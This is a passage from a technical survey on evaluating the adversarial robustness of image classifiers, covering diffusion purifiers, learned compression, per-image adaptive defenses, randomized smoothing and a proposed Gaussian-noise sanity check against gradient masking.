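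*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured how much of the protection comes from randomness by giving the attacker the defense's random choices. It concludes that purifiers mainly evade the attack through randomness and cannot remove the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes the accuracy under this attack as 16.8%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) includes that figure among the results it compares with its own purifier. *TARO* (2026) tested two purifiers against smooth, natural-looking changes with no ℓp-norm limit.

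| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Evaluation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | their own | 69.71% |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | Croce and colleagues | 33.7% |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | later ℓ∞ attack, listed in *PurSAMERE* | 37.65% |
| DiffPure | same later attack | 42.2% |
| Diffusion purifier | attacker knows the random choices | 16.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, different sampler | attacker knows the random choices | 4.98% |
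| DiffPure variant | smooth changes without an ℓp limit | 0.0% |

The last three rows don't refute an ordinary ℓ∞ claim, because a real attacker can't know random choices the defense hasn't made yet, and a claim about changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover larger ones. The fairest figure for DiffPure in the table is 42.2%, which is still well above an ordinary network's accuracy of zero under attack.

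Yoon and colleagues reported that, on the CIFAR-10 version of the common corruptions benchmark, their purifier was more accurate on average than the adversarially trained networks they considered comparable. Under attack, though, its accuracy was 33.7%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training. A reader who judged by accuracy under corruptions would have ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

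DiffPure also does better on corrupted pictures. According to *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), it raised an ordinary network's accuracy on the same benchmark from 75.6% to 81.9%, but added little to networks that were already robust. These averages include blur, weather and color changes, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle color changes. The gain is probably larger on Gaussian noise alone, since diffusion models learn to remove such noise.

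Both purifiers would thus probably have passed the noise test, and fairly, since both keep some real robustness. But the test would not have shown that the 2021 purifier's true robustness was about half the reported figure.

Defenses of this kind that need less computation do worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied defenses for AI agents that read pictures of web pages. Against an attacker who didn't know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew the defense, accuracy was 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

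### Compression that redraws the picture

Compression discards detail, and compression defenses are meant to discard the adversarial perturbation along with it. Neural networks can now compress images too. Some of these compressors try to stay close to the original, pixel by pixel. Others aim for realism and invent plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, to replace what was lost.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed several compressors in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked the combined systems. In the table, the direct attack follows the gradient through the compressor. The last column gives the most successful of several attacks, some of which replaced that gradient with an approximation. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images, and CRDR and MRIC have adjustable realism.

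| Compressor before a ResNet-50 | Clean | Direct attack, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 21.2% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

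Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, the direct attack did no worse, so the gradient had given the attack no useful information. Repeating JPEG compression 50 times also masks gradients. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds but 7.1% when it computed them through only one.

The realistic compressors resisted attack better, but their accuracy was still low. On 5,000 pictures at 8/255, CRDR's accuracy after 400 attack steps instead of ten was 6.5% with high realism and 1.5% with low. It was still falling, from 7.5% and 1.7% at 200 steps. At 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.2% and 7.7%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these systems harder to attack and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The comparison supports the first claim, but they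 also find some masking in CRDR, so its true accuracy under attack may be lower than measured. CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all eleven robust classifiers they combined it with.

They report no accuracy in noise for any compressor, though it would have been very informative for Hyperprior. If images were robust to perturbations up to 8/255 and the decision boundary were flat and randomly oriented, the nearest error would be about 9.7 away in ℓ2 at ImageNet's usual image size. Noise at σ = 0.4 would then cause practically no errors, and accuracy should stay near 78.7%. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested got 26.8% on the three noise corruptions. Hyperprior aims to reproduce its input faithfully, so it probably reproduces much of the noise too and would have failed this check.

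It is hard to predict how the realistic compressors will handle random noise. They might smooth it away or turn it into texture that was not in the original image, and either could happen in a system that keeps some accuracy under attack.

Räber and colleagues do give one figure for random noise, from an experiment on Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier. The system classified 27% of pictures correctly with noise at 64/255, compared with 61.3% of clean pictures. They used the 27% to judge an attack of the same size, which reduced accuracy to 12%, and considered the two results comparable. With only 100 pictures, the 27% and 12% have standard errors of three to four points, so the attack probably did lower accuracy more than the noise. They don't give the undefended classifier's accuracy in the same noise, so the 27% can't serve as a noise test.

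Attacking such a purifier takes so much computation that Räber and colleagues managed only about 16 pictures a day on one high-end graphics processor. Running the defense takes over an hour per 100 pictures on a consumer card, so testing one noised copy of 1,000 pictures would take about ten hours. The noise check's speed matters most for these defenses, but they also pass it almost automatically.

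### Defenses that adapt to each picture

Some defenses run an optimization for every picture they classify. They adjust either the picture, until an auxiliary network rates it as clean, or the classifier's internal values. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10, including the 2021 purifier. The last column gives the accuracy of the static model, their name for the classifier without this optimization. The attack limit is 8/255 in every row except the one for corrected activations, where it is 2/255.

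| What the defense adapts | Reported | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles toward a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Activations, corrected layer by layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Picture, to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Picture, to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Picture, so that altered copies get similar scores | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
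| Picture, to satisfy a jointly trained discriminator | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Picture, to satisfy a separate discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Picture, to agree with learned natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Picture, by adding noise and denoising | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defenses built on a robust static model improved on that model, and four made it worse. Adaptation also made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

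Croce and colleagues give no noise results. The noise test compares a defense with an undefended classifier, but five of these defenses start from an adversarially trained one. They would probably have passed because of that training, even if the adaptation contributed little. To measure what the adaptation adds, the test should compare them with the static model instead.

One defense changes the picture to make the static model, the classifier without the defense, more confident in the label it already prefers. Apart from rare numerical slips, the labels stay the same, so the defended and static models make the same errors and would have the same error rate in random noise. The defense only flattens the loss, as multiplying the classifier's scores by 1,000 does. Under an attack that uses only labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defense.

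The predictions are less certain for defenses that actually change labels. Accuracy under attack fell from 51.0% to 3.7% for the defense that compares altered copies of a picture, so a useful check should reject it. But Croce and colleagues note that adapting a model at test time has shown promise on common corruptions, so this defense might lower the error in noise and pass anyway.

The defense that looks for natural structure compares each picture with others in the same batch, so a picture's label depends on the rest of the batch. Its error set is defined only once the other pictures are fixed. A tester who adds noise to the whole batch therefore measures something different from one who adds it to only one picture. The isoperimetric bound holds in both cases, but when the whole batch is noised, it applies to distances between batches rather than between single pictures.

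## Defenses that use randomness

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image, such as adding noise to the image or to the network's internal values, switching off random neurons, or randomly resizing and padding the image. The same image can get the right label on one try and a wrong one on the next, so the classifier has no fixed error set. Instead, each image x has an error probability e(x), the share of the defense's random draws that give a wrong label.

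### Three error rates for one image

A tester can report three different numbers for the same image:

- The single-draw error is e(x) itself, the chance that one run of the defense gives a wrong label.
- The vote error is the chance that the most common label over many runs is wrong. With two labels and enough runs, it approaches 0 if e(x) is below one half and 1 if e(x) is above it.
- The repeat error is the chance of at least one wrong label in k independent runs, which is 1 − (1 − e(x))ᵏ.

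The three errors are equal for a classifier without randomness but can differ greatly for a randomized one. The right one to report depends on how people use the system. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can upload it repeatedly and needs only one success, so the repeat error describes that risk.

Suppose the undefended classifier's boundary is flat and lies 0.5 from a clean image, and a defense adds Gaussian noise of level 0.25 to every image before classifying it. By the half-space formula, the single-draw error on the clean image is Φ(−0.5/0.25), or 2.3%. If a tester then adds independent noise at σ = 0.1, the variances add, so the total noise level is √(0.25² + 0.1²), or 0.269. The single-draw error rises to Φ(−0.5/0.269), or 3.2%.

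| Tester's noise level σ | Undefended classifier | Defense, single draw | Defense, large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 3.2% | 0.00003% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 10.6% | 14.5% | 10.6% |

The defense's single-draw error rises only from 2.3% to 3.2% because the defense adds so much noise of its own that the tester's noise makes little difference. The boundary is still 0.5 away. A tester who plots only this error may conclude that the defense makes the classifier insensitive to noise. The undefended column prevents this mistake by showing that the defense does worse than the undefended classifier at every noise level.

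The opposite mistake is to put 3.2% and σ = 0.1 into the half-space formula, which gives a distance of 0.19, much too short. Using the total noise level of 0.269 gives the correct distance, 0.5.

When the boundary is flat, a majority vote over many noisy runs gives the same labels as the original classifier. If an image lies on the correct side of the boundary, more than half of its noised copies do too, so the majority is right. If an attacker takes an image that is 0.5 from the boundary and moves it 0.49 toward the boundary, the single-draw error is 48.4%, and a vote needs about 5,300 runs to get the right label 99% of the time. If the attacker moves the image more than 0.5, the majority is wrong. The adversarial distance is therefore 0.5, the same as without the defense.

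The error over repeated tries is far worse. With a 2.3% chance of error on each try, the defended classifier has a 68% chance of making at least one error in 50 tries on the clean image, which the undefended classifier always gets right.

### Randomized smoothing

The vote achieves nothing for a flat boundary, but it can do a lot for a neural network, and it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base network f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise at level σ. Suppose f labels a share p of those copies correctly, with p above one half. Then g gives the correct label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

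R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.25 and f classifies 99% of the noised copies correctly, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. No attack can change the vote with a perturbation smaller than R, whatever the network's gradients look like.

The proof bounds the damage a perturbation of length δ could do. The perturbation moves the whole cloud of noised copies by δ, and all we know about f is that it is right on a share p of the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that among all networks with that share, the one that loses the most accuracy when the cloud moves is the one whose errors fill a half-space directly in the path of the movement. That network is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ) of the moved cloud, which is above one half exactly when δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 63% of the votes correct, and one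 of length 0.58 could bring them down to 50%.

σΦ⁻¹(p) is the half-space distance again, because the noise error rate μ is 1 − p, which makes it equal to −σΦ⁻¹(μ). In the isoperimetric bound, this distance is an upper limit on how far the median noisy copy can be from the nearest error of f, whereas here it is a lower limit on how far the clean image is from the nearest error of g. The half-space is the extreme case in both results. Among all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space gains the fewest copies when it widens in every direction and the most when the cloud of copies moves straight toward it.

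An earlier example shows why the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the base network. The error set there was the part of a half-space that lies inside three thin slabs. It contained only 0.016% of noised copies at σ = 0.1, but it included a point 0.1 from the image. Wherever an attacker moves the image, at most one noised copy in a thousand falls inside all three slabs, so the error set can never win the vote. The smoothed classifier therefore has no adversarial example at that point, although the base network does.

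The other example shows that a base network can be robust and still be useless for smoothing. It is a classifier that is right within 0.5 of an image and wrong everywhere else. It mislabels nearly all noised copies of the image, so the smoothed classifier mislabels even the clean image.

The robustness proof for a smoothed classifier starts from accuracy in the same noise that the vote uses, while for other defenses, accuracy in noise is evidence from which a tester tries to infer robustness.

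### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noised copies to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns it. They use the count to compute a lower limit for p, chosen so that the procedure issues a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. If f returns the guessed label on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, using the lower limit instead of 0.99 reduces the radius only from 0.58 to 0.57. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

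Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. This explains the zeros in the table, which gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise level σ of the vote | No radius required | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
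| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. The base networks were trained on images with the same level of noise, because an ordinary network rarely recognizes such noisy images. On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

These certificates need far more computation than the noise test, which can use a single noised copy of each image. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card from 2018. Classifying without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced that to 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by moving an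 image to just inside its certified radius, where the votes split almost evenly.

The certified radius is a minimum, and the true distance to the nearest error can be much larger. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports that PGD-style attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier succeeded on 17% of certified images when allowed perturbations up to 1.5 times the radius, and on 53% at twice the radius. Cohen and colleagues also construct a base classifier whose vote is never wrong even though the certified radius is as close to zero as one likes.

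A certificate doesn't guarantee that the smoothed classifier would pass the noise test. On CIFAR-10, test noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, nearly ten times the certified radius of 0.58. Adding it to the smoothing noise raises the total σ that reaches f from 0.25 to 0.269, and the typical noise length from 13.9 to 14.9. Noise lengths vary so little that the two distributions hardly overlap, so f could in principle be right on one and wrong on the other. In practice, a network trained on noise at σ = 0.25 should handle σ = 0.269 nearly as well.

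### Where the guarantee stops

The certificate covers ℓ2 perturbations, but most defenses claim protection in ℓ∞. Shifting each of an image's n color values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so a certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0105, or 2.7 brightness steps, compared with the eight that defenses usually claim. Shifting every value by eight steps produces an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and even at a radius of 1.5 the best network in the table certifies only 14% of images.

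The problem is much worse for larger images. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 color values, and shifting each by eight steps gives a change of length 12.2. With p at 99%, certifying robustness at that distance would require noise with σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind doesn't solve this. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that if a kind of noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius for every possible base network, then its variance on at least 99% of the color values must grow in proportion to the total number of color values. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √n is almost the best one can do. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar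 conclusion for noise that is independent from one color value to the next.

"Almost the best" refers to how the noise grows with image size. At any particular size, there is still a large gap between the noise the theorem requires and the noise Gaussian smoothing needs. Suppose the winning label leads the runner-up by 50 percentage points on an ImageNet picture, and we want to certify eight brightness steps. By my calculation, the theorem of Blum and colleagues requires a noise level of at least about 0.6, averaged over the color values, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 18. A noise level of 0.6 is heavy, but a classifier might still work with it, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a much better scheme in this case.

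Both theorems concern guarantees that hold for every base network. A particular smoothed network may well resist ℓ∞ attacks beyond its certificate, but the vote count doesn't prove it.

### Repeated tries and fixed seeds

Smoothing needs randomness for its proof, but it's less clear that randomness makes a classifier harder to fool. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that it usually doesn't. They made defenses deterministic by fixing the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, so that every image receives the same noise every time.

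Their first argument uses the repeat error, which they call the "nag factor" after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. On a single try, the randomized and fixed versions are equally accurate on average. If the randomized version is right with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, while the fixed version's answer never changes. In the flat-boundary example, the chance of getting the clean image wrong at least once in 50 tries is 2.3% for a fixed draw and 68% for the randomized version.

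Voting reduces the problem considerably. If a single run is wrong 2.3% of the time, a vote of five runs is wrong about once in 9,000 tries, and the chance of at least one error in 50 tries is 0.6%. Lucas and colleagues still found that randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy as the attacker repeated the same image, even with 100 noised copies per vote. They ran 100,000 noised copies of each test image through the base network and grouped the answers into votes. The losses presumably come from images where the vote is close.

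Their other argument is that randomness adds little robustness on a single try. They ran the same PGD attack against randomized and fixed versions of three defenses. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each vote used about five copies or more. The second defense uses a classifier that also estimates how probable a picture is. It adds noise to the picture, then adjusts it to raise that estimate. Its two versions were about equally robust.

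The third defense, the diffusion purifier DiffPure, kept 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the purification, not the randomness.

The jump from 67% to 83% looks more like a weakness of the attack than a gain in robustness. An attacker who targeted only one of the two patterns and submitted the image twice would meet that pattern once on average, so the two-pattern version can't be much more robust than the one-pattern version. Even 67% may be too high. When a later evaluation gave the attacker a diffusion purifier's random choices, the figure was only 16.8%, though the evaluation's settings may have differed.

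Fixing the random seed makes a defense easier to test because the classifier then has a fixed error set. Lucas and colleagues used this for a brute-force check called a subspace grid sweep. They choose a slice of one to six dimensions through the image, try every point on a grid within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and check whether PGD finds errors in the same slice. They demonstrated the sweep on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. Others had already shown that this defense masks its gradients.

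| Share of vulnerable images found | Grid sweep | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 98% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

With a single start, PGD missed more than a third of the defended network's vulnerable images. With 20 starts, the gap between PGD and the grid sweep was only four points, so a tester who ran PGD many times might not have seen the gap as a warning.

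Fixing the seed loses the certificate. If the attacker knows the noise patterns, the vote no longer samples the noise at random, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the experiments, an attacker who knew the patterns did no better against the fixed vote than against the randomized one, provided the vote had at least five copies. Lucas and colleagues point out this mismatch between theory and experiment but don't resolve it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and otherwise evaluating a deterministic version of the defense as well.

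### How much averaging an attack needs

An attacker who can't predict the defense's random choices can average the gradient over many of them, and the attack's success depends on how many. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per gradient step. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 points at a limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so it had probably not reached its lowest value. Testing with only five draws would therefore have overstated the defense's robustness at the larger limits by about 19 points or more.

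Evaluations can also underestimate a defense's accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saves the images that an attack produces, then measures accuracy by running the defense on them as many times as desired. On images from an earlier attack on purifiers, this gave substantially higher accuracy than originally reported.

This can happen when an attack checks the label after every step and stops at the first error, so it measures the repeat error. In the flat-boundary example, a 50-step attack would be counted as successful on 68% of such images without changing any pixels. Measuring again with fresh draws would give the single-draw error of 2.3%.

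*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* questions attacks that average over a defense's random choices, because the defense uses different choices when it classifies the image. The paper treats such an attack as a transfer attack, meaning one developed on one classifier and used on another. It tested this with adversarial images made under one fixed set of random choices and evaluated under another. The resulting accuracy matched the figures others had reported for diffusion defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

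This suggests that much of the reported robustness comes from the mismatch between the two sets of choices. The mismatch protects against an attacker who gets one try and can't predict the choices, but repeated tries weaken that protection.

Attacks that see only the classifier's scores have more trouble with randomness, because they compare the scores of slightly different images and the noise can hide the difference. Averaging helps these attacks too. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) ran one such attack, Square, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged up to ten queries at each step. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defense and 70% against two others. The paper reports that its own defense did better and still cut the attack's success by at least about 45%.

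That defense multiplies the network's scores by a random number. If the number is positive, the labels don't change, so the defense fails the noise test. But the paper claims only that the defense hinders attackers who rely on scores, and the test doesn't check that claim.

A good result against Square is weak evidence for a randomized defense. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 81.81% accuracy under Square for its randomized defense, close to the clean accuracy of 86.81%, but accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of steps rose to 100. The paper doesn't treat even the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness as a worst case, and says that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

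### Noise shaped to fit the network

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues added noise to the values inside a network instead of to the image. Their inspiration was the brain, where cortical cells respond differently each time they receive the same stimulus. They asked whether noise protects a network better when it varies in the directions that attacks exploit.

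Their main network was small and classified 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of clothing. They trained it normally, altered the training pictures with an attack or a corruption, and recorded how the second layer's responses changed. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same pattern of variation as those changes, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later ones on clean pictures with the noise on.

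The comparisons used uncorrelated noise with a separate strength for each neuron, noise of equal strength everywhere, and no noise. The total strength was the same for all three kinds of noise. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with an attack limit of ε = 0.16 on the 0–1 scale.

| Test | Shaped noise | Separate strength per neuron | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
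| PGD attack | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 4 of 5 | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise, severity 4 of 5 | 82% | 72% | 69% | 57% |

(The running text gives 55% for shaped noise against AutoPGD at a limit of 0.166. That figure matches the study's own result at 0.10, so the limit is probably a misprint.)

Shaped noise clearly beats the other kinds under the same attacks, but the absolute figures are less reliable because the attacks were not very strong. Preble and colleagues took the attacks from a public toolbox and report only one setting, the size limit. They don't describe averaging over the network's noise, so each gradient probably came from a single draw. In *DRIFT*, using 20 draws instead of 5 changed the result by 19 points, so the 33% is best read as an upper limit.

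The Square row shows the same weakness. Equal noise, which has no special shape, raised accuracy from 6% to 59% under Square but only from 0% to 4% under AutoPGD, so most of the gain under Square seems to come from disrupting the attack.

Under PGD at a limit of 0.1, adversarial training reached 74% accuracy and shaped noise reached 57%. The true gap is probably wider, because the randomness in shaped noise weakens PGD, while an adversarially trained network makes no random choices.

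The defense's 82% accuracy in Gaussian noise, against 59% without it, does not support its 33% accuracy under AutoPGD, because the 82% and the 33% come from different networks. Preble and colleagues normally shaped the defense's noise using the same disturbance they then tested. For the 82% result, they fitted it to Gaussian image noise and set its variance to a quarter of that used against AutoPGD. Like networks trained on noisy images, this network was prepared for the noise test it passed.

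In an experiment that bears more directly on the idea behind the noise test, Preble and colleagues attacked networks whose internal noise they had shaped with Gaussian image noise instead of adversarial examples. Under AutoPGD, these networks kept 69% accuracy at a limit of 0.04, against 72% for networks shaped with AutoPGD itself. At 0.18, they kept 33%, against 25% for the AutoPGD-shaped networks. Shaping with impulse noise or snow gave less protection, and the other corruptions gave little or none.

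The directions in which Gaussian noise disturbs this network therefore seem to overlap with those that attacks use, as expected from Ford and colleagues' account of adversarial examples. The evidence comes mostly from one small network under attacks that probably ignored its randomness. Preble and colleagues also found a benefit from shaped noise in a larger network on CIFAR-10, at limits of 4/255 and 8/255, but didn't test whether noise shaped by one disturbance protects that network against another.

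## Running the test and reading it beside other checks

Most of the false alarms and false passes described so far trace back to choices that a tester makes before drawing any noise. The noise can enter the system at the wrong point or at the wrong strength, or the tester can compare the defense with the wrong classifier. This procedure avoids the known mistakes:

1. Write down the claim, with its norm, its limit and the share of pictures it covers, and convert an ℓ∞ limit to an ℓ2 distance.
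2. Choose three or more noise levels and name the pixel scale.
3. Draw the noise in memory and add it to the picture that enters the whole defended system, before any rounding, denoising, resizing or detection.
4. Run the same noisy pictures through an undefended classifier, a noise-trained one and an adversarially trained one, with the same architecture where possible.
5. Report each classifier's clean accuracy next to its accuracy in noise.
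6. For a few hundred pictures, draw 1,000 noisy copies each and report an error rate for every picture.
7. Count right answers, wrong answers and rejected pictures separately.

The lowest noise level should make the undefended classifier err often enough to measure, and the highest should leave the noise-trained classifier right on most pictures. On CIFAR-10, with color values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 meet both conditions. On ImageNet, σ = 0.4 is also usable.

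On the 0–255 scale, the three CIFAR-10 levels are about 13, 26 and 51. Many networks rescale their input so that the color values have a standard deviation of 1 over the training set. CIFAR-10's standard deviation is about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so noise of 0.1 added after rescaling is only 0.025 on that scale. If the nearest error is 0.16 away, the half-space formula gives an error rate of 5.5% at σ = 0.1 and less than one in a billion at σ = 0.025. A tester who adds noise of 0.1 after the rescaling could conclude that an undefended network is immune to it.

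Noise pushes some color values below 0 or above 1, and testers usually clip them back into range. The isoperimetric bound still holds after clipping, because clipping never moves two pictures farther apart. A noisy copy is therefore at least as close to an error after clipping as it was before.

The noise-trained control shows that the noisy pictures are still recognizable and that the test can detect an improvement. The adversarially trained control shows how much a working defense improves results on this kind of data. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse in noise than an ordinary one. Where that happens, a new defense's failure on the noise test is weak evidence against it, because a network known to be robust fails too.

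Testing every classifier on the same noisy pictures makes small differences measurable. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 34% of 10,000 noisy pictures. If they were tested on different pictures, the difference between their error rates would have a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. With shared pictures, the difference depends only on the pictures that exactly one classifier gets wrong. If these make up 5% of the total, the standard error is 0.22 points.

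If a single picture has error rate μ under noise, at least half of its noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. If the model classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, μ is probably below 0.3%. The distance bound is then at least about 2.75σ, or 0.55 at σ = 0.2, so the test gives no evidence against a claim of protection up to 0.5.

Defenses that reject suspicious inputs need the separate count in step 7. Suppose such a system labels 300 of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, mislabels 20 and rejects 680. Its error rate is 2% if a rejection counts as a success, 70% if it counts as an error, and 6.3% if the tester leaves rejections out. The bound should use the 2% figure, since an attacker has to get a wrong label past the detector. At σ = 0.1, a 2% error rate means that at least half the copies are within 0.21 of an accepted error. The 68% rejection rate is a drawback, and how serious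 it is depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues note that some applications can refuse very noisy inputs while others must classify them, and recommend a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold tightens.

### The compressed-image trap

The rule about adding noise in memory comes from an accident Ford and colleagues describe. They tested one noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmark. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which have the same kind and severity of noise but are saved as JPEGs. It labeled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version, which people can hardly tell apart from the original, "submarine" with 52%.

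JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block only coarsely. Gaussian noise is largely fine detail, so after compression it is no longer independent from pixel to pixel, unlike the noise the network had learned to handle. A tester who uses the JPEG files also adds a compression step before every classifier.

The effect of compression depends on the network, so readers can't tell whether it hid a real improvement in accuracy under noise unless they know how the noisy images were stored. Anyone who has to save noisy images should use a lossless format. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels changes each by at most 0.002, a fiftieth of the noise level at σ = 0.1.

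### Two kinds of noise in the 2019 guide

The evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues appeared a few weeks after the preprint by Ford and colleagues, which Carlini co-wrote. The guide's checklist mentions random noise twice, for different purposes.

In their guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation, citing Ford and colleagues. They list this test with rotations, shifts and common corruptions as ways to test broader threat models when a defense claims general robustness. They add that developers must not train on these tests. This advice doesn't cover defenses that claim only ℓ∞ protection, although most of the defenses that masked their gradients made that kind of claim. So Carlini and colleagues use heavy noise to check a claim of general robustness, whereas Ford and colleagues also proposed it as a check on the original claim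 of adversarial robustness.

The other item is to add random noise of the same size as the attacker's limit, with at least 10,000 draws per picture. A later passage suggests a few hundred thousand draws for about a hundred pictures, starting far from each picture and, after each error, searching only at smaller distances.

The table gives the expected number of errors in 10,000 draws around one CIFAR-10 image when a defense claims protection up to 8/255. It assumes a flat, randomly oriented boundary. A boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1.39 just satisfies the claim, and one at 0.16 is typical of the undefended networks described earlier.

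| Noise | Boundary at 0.16 (claim false) | Boundary at 1.39 (claim true) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, within ±8/255 per value | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 550 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 2,100 | 0 |

Uniform noise within the limit moves the picture toward the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.018. A boundary at 0.16 is almost nine standard deviations away, so even a few hundred thousand draws would miss it. To find an error with 10,000 draws, the boundary would have to be within about 0.067, a twentieth of the claimed distance. The version that starts far away does little better, since with 300,000 random directions the closest error it finds would be about 2.0 from the picture, twelve times the true distance.

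An error inside the limit disproves the claim for that picture, whatever the shape of the error set. If an attack had found no error for that picture, the error also shows that the attack missed one. The 550 errors at σ = 0.1 all lie far outside the limit, so they count against the claim only through the half-space model or a comparison with other classifiers. A tester should try noise both inside and outside the limit, but finding no errors inside it gives almost no reassurance.

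### Signs of masking, and a defense that showed none

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack has run into masked gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds errors that the attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the attack's success.

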